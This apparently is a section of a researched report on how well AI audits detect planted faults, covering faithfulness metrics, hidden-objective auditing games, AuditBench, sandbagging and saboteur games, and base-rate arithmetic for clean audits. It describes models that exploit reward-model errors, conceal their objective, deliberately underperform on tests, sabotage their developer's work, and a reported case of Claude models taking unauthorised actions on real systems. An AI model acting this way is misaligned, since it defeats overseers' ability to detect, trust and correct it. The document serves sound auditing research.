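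No number of clean conversations with a model could establish that nobody has tampered with it if the developer is capable and dishonest. The evaluator would have to examine how the company made the model, including who could change the training code and data, whether tamper-proof records exist, and whether an independent team can repeat key training steps with randomness that the company did not choose.

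## Calibrating the tests on models with known answers

An audit that finds nothing wrong with a model may have missed a fault. Laboratories that test blood for a drug check for such misses by running the test on samples they have spiked and on samples they know are clean. Evaluators can similarly change a language model so that they know its faults or the reasons for its behavior, then check whether their method finds them. They also need models with nothing to find, because a method that flagged every model would catch every fault without distinguishing faulty models from sound ones.

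Researchers call a model with a planted fault a model organism. They plant faults because when misalignment arises on its own, the truth about it is often unknown, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out.

### Explanations with a known reason

One way to get known answers is to ask experts. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses expert labels for over 1,000 chains of thought to compare eleven methods of detecting unfaithful reasoning. But if Jacovi and Goldberg are right that nobody can judge faithfulness by reading, these labels record only how the reasoning looked to the experts, and a method that matches the labels may repeat the experts' mistakes.

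Labels can also mislead when their documentation is wrong. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that one benchmark's labels were sound, but its documentation had swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. The paper concludes that automatic metrics fail when models answer wrongly. Anyone who trusted the documentation could have concluded instead that they fail when models answer correctly.

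Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create the known answer themselves. They take the question "Is Rihanna a singer?" and make two versions of a model, one that believes Rihanna is a researcher and one that believes she is a lawyer. Both answer no. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful for one version and unfaithful for the other, though the answer is the same. A good test of faithfulness should give the faithful explanation the higher score. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, had named this property diagnosticity:

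diagnosticity = pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher ÷ all pairs

Zaman and Srivastava tried seven tests on two models and four tasks. The table gives the results for simple fact-checking, the task on which their edits to the models worked best. Guessing would give a score of 0.5.

| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the reasoning with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 |
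| Cut the reasoning short | 0.752 | 0.416 |
| Paraphrase the reasoning | 0.561 | 0.563 |
| Compare which input words drove the answer and the reasoning (CC-SHAP) | 0.559 | 0.598 |
| Insert a mistake into the reasoning | 0.493 | 0.405 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 | 0.077 |
| Insert a random word into the question | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Replacing the reasoning with dots identified the faithful explanation 82 per cent of the time for Qwen but only 28 per cent of the time for Gemma. An evaluator who had checked the test on Qwen and then used it on Gemma would have done worse than chance. Paraphrasing was the most reliable test across the four tasks, but its advantage over guessing was statistically significant in only five of eight measurements, and its best score was 0.609. On questions that take several steps of reasoning, no test did significantly better than guessing. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva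 put the criticism more bluntly in the title of their May 2026 paper, *Faithfulness metrics don't measure faithfulness*.

### What defenders of the metrics can answer

The near-zero scores for simulatability and the random-word test show that these tests could not separate the two explanations, not that they ranked the false one higher. As Zaman and Srivastava ran them, both tests give each explanation a pass or a fail, and the formula counts a tie as a miss. A test that passed both explanations every time would therefore score 0. When the researchers scored the dots test as pass or fail, its result for Qwen fell from 0.824 to 0.008.

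The simulatability result is also little evidence about Mayne and colleagues' NSG. Zaman and Srivastava tested whether an explanation helps someone predict the answer it accompanies, and both explanations in a pair accompany the same answer. NSG measures whether an explanation helps someone predict the answer to a different question, on which a researcher and a lawyer might well differ.

Another reply is that the edits did not always establish a known answer. Zaman and Srivastava checked their edits by measuring whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. On a task about analogies between capital cities, it did so less than half the time, probably because the edits contradicted very familiar facts, so low scores on that task may be due to the edits. The main experiments also put the false facts in the prompt and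 used ready-made explanations, not the models' own. Changing the weights instead gave generally lower scores but a similar pattern. Scores did not consistently improve with larger models, up to 72 billion weights.

These replies don't account for the fact-checking results, where the edits worked but the same test still gave opposite verdicts on two models. They do suggest a narrower reading of published scores. Lanham and colleagues showed that a model's algebra answers depended on its written reasoning, because the answers changed when the reasoning was cut short. Zaman and Srivastava's work doesn't dispute that. But a vendor that reports a rise in a "faithfulness score" from 0.6 to 0.7 has not shown that its model's explanations became truer. It would first have to show that the test distinguishes true explanations from false ones on that model and that kind of task.

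### A model with a hidden objective

For harm audits, the known answer is a planted fault. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a fault, and another team tries to find the fault without knowing what it is.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known game. It used the model described earlier that puts chocolate in recipes because it secretly exploits errors in the system that scored its answers. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain, its makers first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs that score answers. Some were harmful, such as a preference against telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them. To win, auditors had to find the objective behind the model's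 odd habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success in earlier work on this task depended crucially on access to the training data, which outside evaluators rarely get. The result is also very imprecise, because with only four teams the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 19 to 99 per cent. The teams could not repeat the test because they now knew the answer.

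### Agents as repeatable auditors

AI agents can start afresh each time, so researchers can repeat the same game often enough to measure a success rate. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave agents the model from the human game. A single agent found the objective 13 per cent of the time, and it often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent.

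Ten agents with independent 13 per cent chances would produce at least one correct report 75 per cent of the time, compared with the 42 per cent success rate observed. Either the agents tended to fail together or the correct report got lost when the findings were combined. The researchers had also used this game to develop their agents, so 42 per cent may overstate the agents' ability.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' agents succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with natural language autoencoders. That rate isn't comparable with the 13 per cent for Bricken and colleagues' agents, because the two sets of agents ran on different models with different software.

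The autoencoder also benefited from earlier work, because the researchers trained it on a layer near the middle of the network, where that work had located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned particular habits but not the motive. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to read.

A published game also gets easier over time, since newer models may have been trained on text about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the original paper.

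### AuditBench

Testing an audit on a single planted fault can't show how well it would detect others. AuditBench therefore contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, with four differently trained versions for each of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

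An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Using only ordinary conversation, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. With this tool, a helper model wrote many fragments of text for the target to continue outside the chat format, where the target's training not to confess had less effect. Tools that read or alter activations helped on some models, but none did as well overall.

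Agents that could read summaries from Petri, the automated auditor described earlier, succeeded slightly less often overall than agents without them. The summaries drew the agents towards some faults and away from others. Agents with the summaries were much better at spotting a model that deferred to users' mistakes (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but much worse at spotting one that withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60).

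The agents' success depended at least as much on how the researchers had planted the fault as on the tool. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

AuditBench scores detection leniently and does not measure false alarms. Agents could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. Every model had a planted behaviour, so an agent that concluded a model had one was always correct.

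### Games that include sound models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that penalizes false alarms. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two that sandbagged (deliberately underperformed on a test) and three that did not, and added distracting quirks such as double negatives. With 160 person-hours, the auditing team caught one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accused all three of the other models.

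Calling all five models sandbaggers without testing any would have been correct for two, one more than the auditors got right. When the auditors could also train the models, they found the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly.

Anthropic had better results in an easier test. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without teaching them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign models. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. Working alone, the automated auditor caught only one saboteur. It had flagged damning behaviour by the other two in individual transcripts, but omitted it when summarising about 2,100 transcripts.

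The samples are too small to give usable rates. Catching three out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37 per cent, and clearing two out of two is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78 per cent. An outside evaluator can collect more data without the vendor's help. Sheshadri and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues have released their models, and Anthropic has announced an open-source copy of the model with the hidden objective on its *Alignment Science Blog*.

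### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose an evaluator has enough data to know that an audit catches 80 per cent of planted faults and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of sound models. Suppose also that 20 per cent of all models have a fault. The table shows the expected results of auditing 1,000 models if the audit catches 80 per cent of naturally arising faults too, and if it catches only 40 per cent of them.

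| | Audit catches 80 per cent | Audit catches 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Faulty models cleared | 40 | 120 |
| Sound models flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Sound models cleared | 720 | 720 |
| Chance that a cleared model is faulty | 40 ÷ 760 = 5 per cent | 120 ÷ 840 = 14 per cent |
| Chance that a flagged model is faulty | 160 ÷ 240 = 67 per cent | 80 ÷ 160 = 50 per cent |

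A clean result cuts the chance of a fault from 20 per cent to 5 per cent with the better audit, but only to 14 per cent with the worse one. If the audit caught just 10 per cent of faults, the same as its false-alarm rate, a clean result would leave the chance at 20 per cent.

The evaluator also has to assume how common faults are, and nobody has a good figure for this. If half of all models were faulty, a clean result from the better audit would still leave an 18 per cent chance of a fault. Evaluators should therefore report the detection and false-alarm rates, so that readers can recalculate that chance using their own assumption about how common faults are.

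A drop from 80 to 40 per cent is plausible. In AuditBench, the average success rate fell by more than half when the researchers changed only how they planted the behaviours and how they trained the models not to confess.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Several findings suggest that planted faults are easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training a model on one narrow subject leaves traces that researchers can see by comparing its activations before and after. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their own models easier to audit than models whose faults emerge more diffusely. A fault that builds up over months of ordinary training may have no clear before and after to compare. The hidden-objective model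 had a similar weakness, because its motive was written down in its training data. Agents that could search only the part of the data containing the invented Oxford study often found it almost at once.

Other planted faults are probably harder to find than accidental ones. Taylor and colleagues' opponents built their models to defeat the auditors, which imitates a malicious developer fairly well but not a training mistake. The sandbagging models also did not have to reason about when to underperform, so there was no plan in a chain of thought for auditors to read. Taylor and colleagues add that a model that did reason about its strategy might be easier to catch, or harder if it adapted to the auditors.

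*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that crudely training a fault into a model can accidentally make the fault harder to find. One set of released models had learned a secret rule for deciding whether to buy a car. Their training had rewarded one-word answers, and some could no longer explain their decisions, so auditors lost an obvious source of clues. The researchers retrained 80 of these models by a gentler method. In the models whose general abilities recovered most, the rule also tended to become easier to detect with a tool that reads likely words from the activations.

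They then planted biases in a medical model, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, which is similar to the bank's problem with postcodes. Models with the racial bias revealed more about it when they had kept more of their medical knowledge, while models with a gender bias revealed less when they had kept more of their conversational ability. These are only correlations, and they point in opposite directions, so an evaluator can't correct for planting by adjusting every detection rate in the same direction. The models trained only on the medical cases had almost none of the readable traces that Minder and colleagues describe, so those traces are not inevitable.

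Evidence from natural faults is more limited. Auditors do find such faults, including the faulty training data that made early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answer English prompts in Russian. But we can't calculate a detection rate from these discoveries, because nobody knows how many faults the same audits missed.

Audits are known to have missed severe misalignment at least once. In January 2026, Treutlein and colleagues concluded that Anthropic's audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company. That summer, Claude models took unauthorised actions against real systems, and Anthropic conceded that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. These incidents show that a high score on one planted fault guarantees little about a natural fault of another kind. They don't refute the January result, which concerned a different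 kind of misconduct.

An evaluator can reduce the problem by planting each fault in several ways, adding fault-free models with harmless quirks, and using the lowest detection rate in the calculation instead of the average. Vendors could help by giving auditors old model versions whose natural faults were discovered later, as long as the auditors have not heard of those faults. That would give a detection rate for natural faults, though only for the kind that somebody eventually finds.
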